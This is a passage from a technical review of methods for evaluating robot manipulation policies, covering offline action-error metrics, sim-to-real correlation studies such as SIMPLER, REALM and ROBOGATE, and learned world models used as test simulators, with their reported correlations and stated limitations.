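Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which the arm never left its starting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts across the study and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's, but in none of ACT's or $\pi_{0.5}$'s. When the arm left its starting position, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time with 200 demonstrations and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 73% of the time. Among all SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm left its starting position, held-out error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81.

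The held-out set could not reveal this failure because the demonstrator always started moving. The closest it comes is the frames just before the first movement, where the recorded action is to hold still, so a policy that never starts gets them right. When Cowling removed the idle frames from the training data, success in matched Diffusion Policy runs rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Error was slightly higher on the trimmed recordings, but the two sets contain different frames, so their errors aren't strictly comparable.

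Lighting also contributed. The robot worked in dimmer light than the demonstrator had used. With the same checkpoints, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Recordings made under the original lights couldn't have shown that sensitivity either.

Cowling also found that validation loss can be a worse guide to training than action error. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss measures the network's error in repairing a demonstration to which the software has added noise. On held-out recordings, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the policies' action error fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through.

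These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, so the exact correlations may not hold for other robots. Recorded data from other robots probably has the same blind spot, though, because any set of successful demonstrations leaves out situations that only a failing policy would create.

### Better offline measures

The best results for offline metrics come from changing which errors count. *Critical Interval MSE*, from June 2026, starts from the observation that much of a demonstration barely affects the outcome. An arm can carry a bottle along a high or low path, but it has to line up precisely with the bottle's neck before it grips. A vision-language model marks the segments of each recording where precision matters, such as grasping, inserting or aligning, and the metric counts only the errors in those segments.

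It also processes the policy's predictions as the robot's software would, for example by averaging overlapping plans. Finally, it allows for small differences in timing. For each marked step $t$, it calculates

$$\ell_t = \min_{P}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \hat a_{t,p} - a_{t,q}\rVert^2$$

where $P$ is a way of pairing the predicted actions with the demonstrator's in order, allowing small shifts. A policy that closes the gripper a moment late therefore gets only a small penalty. The final score is the median of $\ell_t$ over the marked steps.

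Across 27 checkpoints in simulation, the new metric had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Most of the gain came from restricting the error to the marked segments, which alone brought the correlation to −0.78. The checkpoint that scored best on the new metric also had the highest success rate, while the one with the lowest ordinary squared error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often.

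There is less evidence from real robots. It covers four tasks, each tested separately with new surroundings and with new objects, and four levels of training data. For the two tasks where the same people had recorded the training and validation data, the correlation was −1.00 in three of four tests and −0.40 in the other. For the other two tasks, different people had recorded the validation data, and the correlations ranged from −1.00 to +0.40. The policies also differed in how many combinations of objects and surroundings they had trained on. Cowling's result suggests that error may reflect little more than the amount of data, so the perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look.

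The paper states several limits of the metric. It doesn't measure the robot's dynamics, and it can penalise a good policy that solves the task differently from the demonstrator. It suits short tasks better than those that need planning or memory. The metric also wouldn't solve Cowling's starting problem, because ignoring idle frames removes the advantage of a policy that stays still but doesn't add frames in which a stuck arm ought to move.

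Kim and colleagues address the problem that later frames may be irrelevant once a policy has gone wrong. Their metric compares each proposed action with the variation among successful demonstrations in similar situations. An action within the normal range scores 1, and one outside it scores less. The metric then multiplies the scores $p_u$ as the recording proceeds and averages the running product over the recording's $T$ steps:

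$$C_t = \prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t$$

If a policy scores 1 on every step of a 100-step recording except for a 0.2 at step 50, its simple average is 0.992, but $S$ is about 0.59 because every step after the mistake counts for only a fifth as much.

In simulation, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss. Kim and colleagues reversed the sign of the error measures, so a higher correlation is better. In 1,800 physical rollouts covering two policy families and six tasks, the score ranked checkpoints better than the alternatives in both families. These results used settings chosen for each task. In simulation, using the same settings for every task lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues say that the score only ranks checkpoints, can't establish whether a policy would recover from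 an error, and doesn't remove the need for physical tests.

In a much wider search, published in October 2026, Abbas and colleagues trained 281 policies from seven families to grasp and insert network connectors, and ran about 1,700 physical trials. For policies with robot trials, they computed 67 offline metrics from held-out recordings, including validation loss, several kinds of action error, and the speed and smoothness of the predicted motion. Because some of that many metrics will match the robot results by luck, they corrected for the number of comparisons and required each correlation to keep its sign when they left out any single policy.

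Only five metrics passed, and only for 21 checkpoints of one policy family on the insertion task. All five measured how short, direct and smooth the predicted path was, and their correlations with insertion success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. They agreed so closely that Abbas and colleagues treat them as a single smoothness score. A policy whose predictions jumped from frame to frame tended to hover or misalign at the socket. For the same 21 checkpoints, validation loss was almost uncorrelated with success (+0.08).

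No metric predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that failed pickups begin at first contact, which recorded observations don't reproduce. A policy that hardly moves could also get a good smoothness score, since its path would be short and smooth.

### When to use recordings to choose a policy

These researchers disagree about whether offline scores should decide which policies get time on the robot. Abbas et al. and Kim et al. recommend using the scores to shortlist policies. Cowling advises against it because the configuration with the lowest error performed worst. A shortlist based on error would also have dropped ACT, which had the highest error in Cowling's study but the highest success rate among the models trained from scratch.

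The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because Kim and colleagues rank checkpoints from the same training run and the smoothness score worked only within one family, while Cowling's clearest warning is about comparing different families. A developer can therefore reasonably use an offline score to discard weak versions of one policy if they have already checked that score against physical results for similar policies. Testing a few low-scoring versions on the robot as well would be wise, since otherwise nobody would discover that using the score had ruled out a good one. Cowling also considers action error useful for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken training runs.

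Developers can also build offline tests for failures they already know about. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of a demonstration, in which the arm is still at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts which policies will start moving on the robot, and nobody would have thought of it before physical trials revealed that some policies fail to start.

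For the bench arm, recordings can show that the software converts commands correctly, that the policy responds in time on the logged data, and that its choices resemble a person's in the situations the person encountered. They can't show how often the arm will get a part into the tray or what it will do after a fumbled grasp. They are even weaker evidence of safety, because if the worker always kept clear of the arm, the log contains no cases of someone within its reach.

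## Does success in simulation predict success on the robot?

In simulation, unlike on a recording, the bench arm can fumble a grasp and the policy then has to deal with the result. In a physics-based simulator, engineers specify the shape, mass and friction of each object, and the software computes forces and movements in small time steps. A reconstructed simulator starts from photographs, scans or recordings of a particular workplace, so the scene resembles the real one more closely, but a physics program usually still computes what happens when things touch. (Simulators that generate video work differently and make different mistakes.)

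Researchers have compared both types with physical robots and reported agreement ranging from nearly perfect to weak. Much of the variation comes from which policies they compared and how they defined agreement.

### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the physical robot. It has several causes, and developers can measure some of them much more easily than others.

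The way the arm follows commands is one of the easier ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common research robots. Its builders took recorded actions from existing demonstrations, replayed them on the simulated arm, and measured how far the gripper strayed from its real path:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\lVert x_i - x_i'\rVert + \frac{\theta_i}{2}\right)$$

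Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the real and simulated gripper positions at step $i$ of $T$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two orientations. The builders then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized $L$. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm had missed a Coke can that the real arm picked up, but after tuning, the simulated arm picked it up too. When the builders deliberately used worse settings, errors in ranking policies roughly doubled or tripled.

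Appearance is harder to correct because policies can react to details that a person would ignore. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of colours copied from the real arm. To correct appearance, SIMPLER places a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and projects real textures onto the objects and arm. Partial correction could widen the gap between simulated and real success rates. On drawer tasks, the gap was 27 percentage points with no correction, 33 points with a corrected drawer and arm against the uncorrected background, and 14 points with everything corrected. The SIMPLER paper suggests that mismatched parts of the scene may have disrupted the policies.

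Contact depends on properties that a camera can't capture. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, although a small push can reveal how it responds to force. An engineer could weigh the metal parts and tilt a plate to see when they slide, but measuring how the gripper's rubber pads deform around an oily edge would be much harder.

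SIMPLER estimated these properties instead of measuring them. It used typical densities, sometimes supplied by GPT-4, and chose friction values to suit each material. To test whether this mattered, it varied the mass of the can, the friction of the gripper and the friction of the drawer's joints over plausible ranges. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. This result is reassuring for picking up a can, but it is weaker evidence for inserting a connector or folding cloth. SIMPLER tested mostly rigid objects because they are the easiest to simulate.

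Engineers can measure sensor noise by pointing a camera at a still scene and latency by comparing timestamps, then add both to the simulation. Wear needs repeated measurement because joints can loosen over months. People are the hardest to simulate because a worker reacts to the arm, gets used to it and sometimes behaves unexpectedly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift, communication delay, actuator degradation and unanticipated human behaviour among the differences between tests and real use, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The comparisons below mainly provide evidence about control, appearance and contact.

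### Two scores for agreement

Researchers usually test several policies in both worlds and compare the success rates. The most common score is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fall on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

$R_i$ and $S_i$ are the real and simulated success rates of policy $i$, $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are their averages, and $N$ is the number of policies. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means the real and simulated success rates fall exactly on an upward-sloping line.

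The paper that introduced SIMPLER also proposed the mean maximum rank violation. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero. The score takes the worst violation involving each policy and averages these:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

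The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two orders disagree and 0 when they agree. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three versions of the bench policy succeed 65%, 45% and 25% of the time on the real arm, and 95%, 75% and 55% in simulation. The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. The simulator also ranks the policies correctly, so the rank violation is 0. Yet it overstates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

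If the simulator swaps the top two policies, giving 75%, 95% and 55%, the correlation falls to 0.5. Each of the top two has a rank violation of 0.20 and the third has none, so the average is 0.13. If the top two had real success rates of 65% and 63%, the same swap would produce an average violation of only 0.013, because choosing the worse policy would lower real success by just two percentage points.

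Estimating a success rate is therefore a different claim from ranking policies, and neither score tests it. To test it, researchers have to report the difference between the real and simulated rates, which may not stay the same for the next policy. In the SIMPLER experiments, Octo-Base and a partly trained version of another policy, RT-1, changed most between simulation and the real world, apparently because they were more sensitive to appearance. Subtracting 30 points from the simulated score of a fourth bench policy could thus give the wrong answer, and researchers would need paired trials to check the correction.

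### SIMPLER in 2024

SIMPLER's main ranking test used six policy checkpoints on a Google robot, which picked up a Coke can, moved one object near another, and opened and closed drawers. Three were versions of RT-1, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. The others were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. All had learned from real robot data. The comparison covered about 1,500 evaluation episodes, including tests on a second robot.

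| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Action error on held-out recordings | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with many randomised scenes | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

Success in simulation predicted success on the robot much better than action error did, at least for these six checkpoints. Matching the simulation to the real scene also worked better than randomising the lighting, textures and backgrounds and then averaging the results.

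However, the policies ranged from a network that had barely begun training to one that had finished, and distinguishing those doesn't require a very accurate simulator. Developers more often have to choose between two decent policies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* explains that when policies perform similarly, small random differences in the physical results can drastically change the Pearson correlation. The paper's stated goal was to give developers a quick signal for improving policies, not to replace real-world tests.

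### Tests with newer policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most useful check on such results, because it compared existing simulators rather than introducing its own. It tested SIMPLER and two simulators from 2025, VLA-Arena and REALM, on five policies that, like OpenVLA, act on images and written instructions. Three were from the $\pi_0$ series, including $\pi_{0.5}$, and two were versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks across the simulators and a physical arm, then changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. They ran 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 physical ones.

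| | Average Pearson correlation | Average rank violation | Change that hurt the policies most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | Layout (new objects not tested) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | Layout |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | New objects |
| Physical robot | – | – | New objects |

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half its 2024 figure. The robot, tasks and policies had all changed, and the new policies may have been closer in ability, so the drop doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong. But a correlation found in one set of tests can't be assumed to hold in another. Within the study, VLA-Arena's ranking matched the physical one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed.

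The physical results are also uncertain. A policy's measured success rate on the robot under one type of change comes from about 45 rollouts, five for each of nine tasks. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points, so some apparent errors in the simulators' rankings may be errors in the physical ranking.

The simulators were better at identifying the best policy than at ranking the others. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked $\pi_{0.5}$ first under all four types of change, and on the robot it came first under three and second under the other. A developer who wanted only the best policy could have used either simulator, but this was a fairly easy test because there were only five candidates and one was a clear favourite.

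A simulator can rank policies moderately well and still point developers to the wrong weakness. In VLA-Arena's simulations, rearranging the scene hurt policies far more than changing the object did, which would have suggested working on layout. On the robot, new objects hurt performance most.

In one part of the study, the researchers replaced the banana in a REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn, and gave the policies a little training on each. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking didn't.

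The study also found that training the policies briefly in REALM before testing them there raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to the different changes matched the physical results less well than with no extra training, perhaps because they had overfitted to the simulated tasks. A drawback of the method is that the network being tested is no longer quite the one the developer wanted to evaluate.

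Simulator builders have reported higher figures. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated picking with 752 physical picking tasks from RoboArena, the network of academic laboratories that runs blind comparisons, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. This is stronger evidence than most builders provide, because the physical results came from a separate evaluation network. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer physical trials.

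*WorldComposer* (2026) used "digital cousins", simulated scenes that resemble real ones without copying every detail. Across four policies, three tasks and several levels of difficulty, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91. The paper also reports that the simulated rates were close to the real ones. Most of these studies emphasise the correlation, so this result is useful evidence that a simulator can sometimes match the real success rate as well, though it comes from the builders' own test.

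*X2Real* had more mixed results. It used a hand-built simulation of a real test booth, with matching lights, objects and robot, to test a policy that had never trained on simulated data. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on general tasks, but it fell to 0.74 with the addition of three precision tasks, at which the policy rarely succeeded in simulation. The comparison appears to be across tasks for a single policy, so it shows how well the simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones, but provides little evidence about whether it can be used to choose between policies.

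On another *X2Real* task, the policy succeeded every time on the robot and 80% of the time in simulation, but it moved differently in each. Success rates don't measure this difference. If the bench arm slid each part along the table's surface in simulation but lifted it high over the worker's side of the table in reality, both runs might count as successes, even though the risk of hitting the worker would be quite different.

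### World Labs' cube test

World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) claims that the company's reconstructed simulations support the same decisions as reality. In the cube-handover test, the company ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 physical ones for each checkpoint. Half of each set used cube positions within the region covered by the policy's final training, and half outside it.

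According to World Labs, policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, across different network designs and stages of training. The simulation also reproduced some failures near the limit of the policy's ability. In one matched pair, for example, the gripper caught the cube close to its edge and almost dropped it, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The accompanying text gives no correlation or rank violation, so it is hard to compare this result with the others. The simulated results are far more precise than the physical ones used to check them. At a 50% success rate, 1,000 simulated trials have a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, while 50 physical trials have one of about ±14. Two checkpoints would need to differ by roughly 20 points on the robot before those 50 trials could reliably separate them. The physical data can therefore confirm that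 the simulator detects large improvements, but not that it ranks similar checkpoints correctly.

Besides the cube test, World Labs shows simulated and physical robots handling cables and boxes in similar ways, and says that policies trained entirely in simulation ran for an hour without help on several real tasks. This is evidence that the simulations are good enough for training, but it doesn't establish that success rates in simulation would match those on the robot. A policy trained in thousands of varied simulated scenes may work in a real one even if none of the simulated scenes was accurate.

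### Searching for failures

Simulation is much better than hardware at finding failures that happen only in unusual conditions. Suppose the bench policy fails in one of every 500 arrangements of parts. The chance of seeing that failure in 50 physical trials is

$$1 - 0.998^{50} \approx 10\%$$

The chance of seeing the failure at least once in 2,000 simulated trials is about 98%, provided the simulator reproduces whatever causes it. A simulator can also help identify something worth trying on the robot, even when its success rates are wrong.

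SIMPLER found in simulation that Octo-Base was sensitive to the colour of the robot arm, while RT-1-X was not. Nobody had tested this on hardware, so the researchers wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper. This small test confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive than RT-1-X.

A rough simulator can also help developers decide what to do about a failure. In *SimEX*, a coding agent tests repairs in simulation between physical trials. Its simulator had only a crude model of cloth for the towel-folding task. With ten minutes of robot time per task, the resulting skills succeeded in 26 of 30 physical trials across three families of tasks, compared with 3 of 30 for the best alternative. The system depended on physical trials during development because skills tuned only in simulation can exploit the simulator's mistakes.

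*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a more systematic search. It varied up to eight conditions, including the friction, mass, size and shape of an object, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joint positions. The first stage consisted of 20,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each condition into equal slices and samples every slice. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its attempts and the UR5e in 74.3%, though the UR5e had a suction gripper and faced fewer varied conditions.

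The second stage concentrated on the boundary between success and failure. For each continuous condition, the program split the Franka results into ten bins and kept the range where the arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. It then ran another 10,000 attempts within those ranges, with extra attention to heavy, slippery objects. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor. About 2,000 of the Franka's 10,283 failures were collisions, too many to risk on a real arm.

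Kim used the Franka results to build a statistical model of when the arm fails. One version gives the friction $\mu^*$ at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms has an even chance of success:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, so a developer should recalculate the boundary before relying on it.

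The paper evaluates a fuller model by its AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The AUC was 0.780 with both stages, compared with 0.754 for a baseline that the paper describes in one place as the first stage alone and in another as a uniform search as large as both stages together. The gain is modest, and if the baseline was the first stage alone, it may come partly from having more data.

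The search also tested a scripted controller, not a learned policy. A scripted controller's failures may vary fairly smoothly with mass and friction, whereas a learned policy might also fail because of a shadow or an unfamiliar colour, neither of which this search varied. More importantly, nobody had confirmed the failures on a robot. Kim says the boundaries hold for the simulated environment and plans 500 physical runs to find out whether they also hold on a robot.

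*ROBOGATE* separately tested seven learned policies in 68 simulated industrial scenes. All seven failed every time, while the scripted controller succeeded every time. One of the learned policies, a version of GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, in a different simulator. Kim attributes the drop to zero to the change of simulator, but the objects, scenes and cameras changed too, and the policy may have memorised parts of the benchmark. The scripted controller's perfect score also doesn't rule out a mismatch in the camera images or in how the software scaled the learned policies' actions. The result is a good reason not to use a benchmark score to predict performance in a new workplace, but it can't show what caused the failures.

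Confirming safety failures raises the same problem. *MANIGUARD* applied its safety rules both in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, in scenes that only roughly matched. The results partly agreed, and the paper calls simulation a "useful, though imperfect" indication of real safety problems. At the bench, a developer could confirm a simulated failure with slippery parts by oiling a few parts and running the arm, but could not safely reproduce a simulated collision with the worker's hand.

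## Learned world models as test environments

Before a developer can test the bench policy in a physics simulator, someone has to model the bin, the parts, the gripper and the lighting. A world model can start from a photograph instead, because it has learned from large amounts of video how scenes tend to change. The developer could edit the photograph to add a new part or a worker's hand, then test the policy in the altered scene. But nobody specifies the masses, friction or contact forces in a world model, so engineers can't look them up when its behaviour seems wrong.

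### How a generated test works

The test begins with an image from the robot's cameras and a written instruction. The policy chooses an action, and the world model generates the images the cameras would record if the robot carried it out. The policy uses those images to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* writes the prediction step as

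$$\hat o_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, \ell)$$

The world model $M_\theta$ generates the next $H$ images $\hat o$ from the images $o$, robot states $s$ and actions $a$ so far, and the instruction $\ell$. After the first step, its inputs include images it generated.

Error can enter in three places. The generated arm may not move as the policy commanded. The objects may not respond as real ones would. For example, a part may rise with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it. The judge may also misread the video. The first two errors build up because each prediction becomes an input to the next. In *GigaWorld-1*, general-purpose video models run for 40 seconds often began plausibly but then lost the camera viewpoint or changed the objects.

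How the world model receives an action greatly affects whether the arm follows it. In one *GigaWorld-1* comparison, a score for following the correct path was 0.158 with no action input, 0.162 when the network received actions through its attention layers, and 0.353 when the researchers drew the actions as maps aligned with the camera images. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) draw the robot's links and joints as a stick figure in every frame, which lets one model learn from several robots and from human hands. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real results for seven policies.

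Some tests give the world model a recorded sequence of actions instead of letting the policy respond to the generated video. If the video shows a part slipping from the gripper, the arm still continues towards the tray because it did so in the original run. A recorded-action test can show whether the world model predicts the right outcome, but not how the policy would act in the generated world. It also can't assess a new policy until that policy has run elsewhere and had its actions recorded. Wu and Gao sort earlier work into closed-loop and recorded-action tests, and place *WorldEval*, which presents world models as a reliable proxy for physical tests, in the second group.

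### Five levels of evidence for the simulator

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a world model needs testing before anyone uses it to test a policy. Engineers build a physics simulator from components they can check against measurements. But a generative world model is a trained network, and its developers can verify it no more directly than they can verify the policy.

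A world model learns $p(o'\mid o,a)$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and an action $a$. It learns this mostly from actions that human drivers or demonstrators chose. If a policy takes an action they never took, the model still generates a video, but no training data supports what the video shows. Off-policy evaluation has the same weakness.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, adapted from the methods engineers use to accredit simulators for safety-critical work. A world model must meet each level's requirements before moving to the next.

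| Level | What the developer must show | What a test result then supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time | Nothing about the policy |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos | The simulated world responds to the policy, though perhaps incorrectly |
| L2: envelope-declared | A declared range of conditions and maximum episode length within which predictions match reality, and a means of detecting and refusing anything outside it | Results are valid within the declared range |
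| L3: failure-attributable | Recognisable signs of failure outside the range, and a way to separate the simulator's failures from the policy's | Failures near and beyond the boundary can be explained, but results outside it still don't count |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes within the range | Results within the range count as evidence in a safety argument |

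For the bench, L1 would require the video to change appropriately when the policy moves the gripper left instead of right. At L2, the developer would list the parts, lighting and episode lengths the model can handle, and the software would reject a photograph of an unfamiliar part. L3 would require a way to tell whether a part fell because the policy opened the gripper or because the generated part came loose by itself. L4 would require comparisons with the physical arm.

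The scheme is still a proposal. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also say that L2 has no general method yet for defining the range and detecting inputs outside it, and that L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce. They call a generative model's sim-to-real gap "immeasurable". That seems too strong, because the comparison they require at L4 measures part of the gap.

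They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 commands covering eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or speeding up, and used a separate network to identify the manoeuvre and path in each generated video.

| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Difference from real video, score more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
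| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest episode with an average error within 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked more like real footage, but Epona followed commands better. Both models passed L1 because they matched the manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Neither completed L2, because the study compared the generated paths with the commands and not with the motion of a real car. The test covered only two models, which also differ in design and training data, so it shows that a model with more realistic videos can be worse at following commands, but not how often this happens.

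### Comparisons with real robots

The most informative closed-loop comparison is in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from Google DeepMind (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Veo 2, a general video generator, further on robot recordings. Their version generates matching views from four cameras. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy both on a two-armed robot and in the generated world, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

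According to the paper, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images and then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in the ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The physical tests supported this ranking, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, but they covered only a few kinds of change. The videos also helped explain some failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

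The same method can search for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The researchers recreated these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. But the paper presents only examples and doesn't report how many predicted hazards proved real or how many real ones the simulator missed, so the results can't support a claim that a policy is safe.

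Choromanski and colleagues say contact remains difficult to simulate, especially with small objects. In one of their examples, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Small metal parts on a bench would be hard for such a simulator to model. An eight-second simulation also may not leave time for the arm to drop a part and try again.

*GigaWorld-1* also uses a closed-loop procedure, but mainly investigates what makes a world model a good evaluator. Its benchmark contains 2,989 paired trajectories from eight tasks, about half of them from people controlling the robot and half from policies. The researchers also collected 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a competition. Since a complete episode contains 20 to 30 segments, this amounts to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. People scored each episode from 0 to 3:

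- 3 for the same outcome as on the real robot and a good video
- 2 for the same outcome and a poor video
- 1 for the wrong outcome and a good video
- 0 for the wrong outcome and a poor video

Across the submitted world models, measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score, higher than any other group of measures. Some of that correlation is built in, because the score gives an extra point for a good video. This may partly explain why the result seems to conflict with the driving test, in which the better-looking model followed commands less well. Other visual measures were misleading. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with the score, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly consistent background.

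The highest reported correlation between predicted and real success rates, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which introduces a world model called HF-WM. The evaluation covered six policies from RoboArena, each with results from the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 policy-session evaluations. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

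This test used recorded actions. For each session, HF-WM received the first image and the actions the policy had taken, so the policies never responded to a generated image. Those actions already contain the policy's reactions to the real scene, and they may reveal the outcome. For example, an arm that goes back to the same spot has probably missed its first grasp. The result is strong evidence that HF-WM can predict what a sequence of actions leads to, but it doesn't show that the same policies would succeed equally often if they had to act on HF-WM's images.

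In Tu and colleagues' one closed-loop experiment, HF-WM predicted the results of four possible actions at each decision, and another model picked the best. This raised a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator from 27.8% to 30.0%. The experiment shows that the predictions have some value for choosing actions, but it doesn't test whether HF-WM can estimate how well a policy performs on a robot.

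### Invented task completions

World models tend to show failed attempts as successes. Robot recordings mostly contain successful demonstrations, so a model may learn that when a gripper closes and rises, an object rises with it. Tu and colleagues measured a related effect by inferring the robot's actions from generated videos and comparing them with the actions given to the world model. For OSCAR, the error was 0.445 on successful attempts and 0.712 on failed ones. For HF-WM, which they trained further on deliberately altered actions, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.328 and 0.336.

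In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a model can follow the arm's motion well and still get the objects wrong. They altered recorded actions to create 160 tests, many of which should have led to missed grasps or other unusual contact. Before its final training stage, their model scored 0.87 out of 1 for following the gripper's path, higher than any outside model they tested, but human reviewers found an implausible interaction between robot and object in 48% of its videos. That figure fell to 6% after training against a model that detects such defects. A world model could therefore pass L1 while being unreliable about whether the gripper is holding anything.

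Li and colleagues also counted invented completions directly. Four policies made 240 attempts in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator, and succeeded in 96. The researchers then gave the recorded actions to two world models, and people judged the videos without knowing which model had generated them.

| | Failures shown as successes (of 144) | Successes shown as failures (of 96) | Predicted success rate (RoboTwin: 40.0%) |
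|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 | 13 | 45.4% |
| DreamTrue | 12 | 11 | 40.4% |

DreamTrue's overall success rate was almost exactly right, but 23 individual outcomes were wrong, and the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. The reference is another simulator, so the figures don't show how often either model would predict success where a real robot would fail. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, which probably made the test easier for it.

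These errors affect weak policies most, because weak policies give the model more failures to turn into successes. If a policy's real success rate is $R$, the simulated rate $S$ is

$$S = (1-m)R + f(1-R)$$

where $f$ is the share of failures shown as successes and $m$ is the share of successes shown as failures. For Ctrl-World, $f$ is about 18% and $m$ about 14%. If those shares were the same for every policy, policies that really succeed 30% and 60% of the time would score about 38% and 59%. The simulator would rank them correctly but show a gap of 21 points instead of 30.

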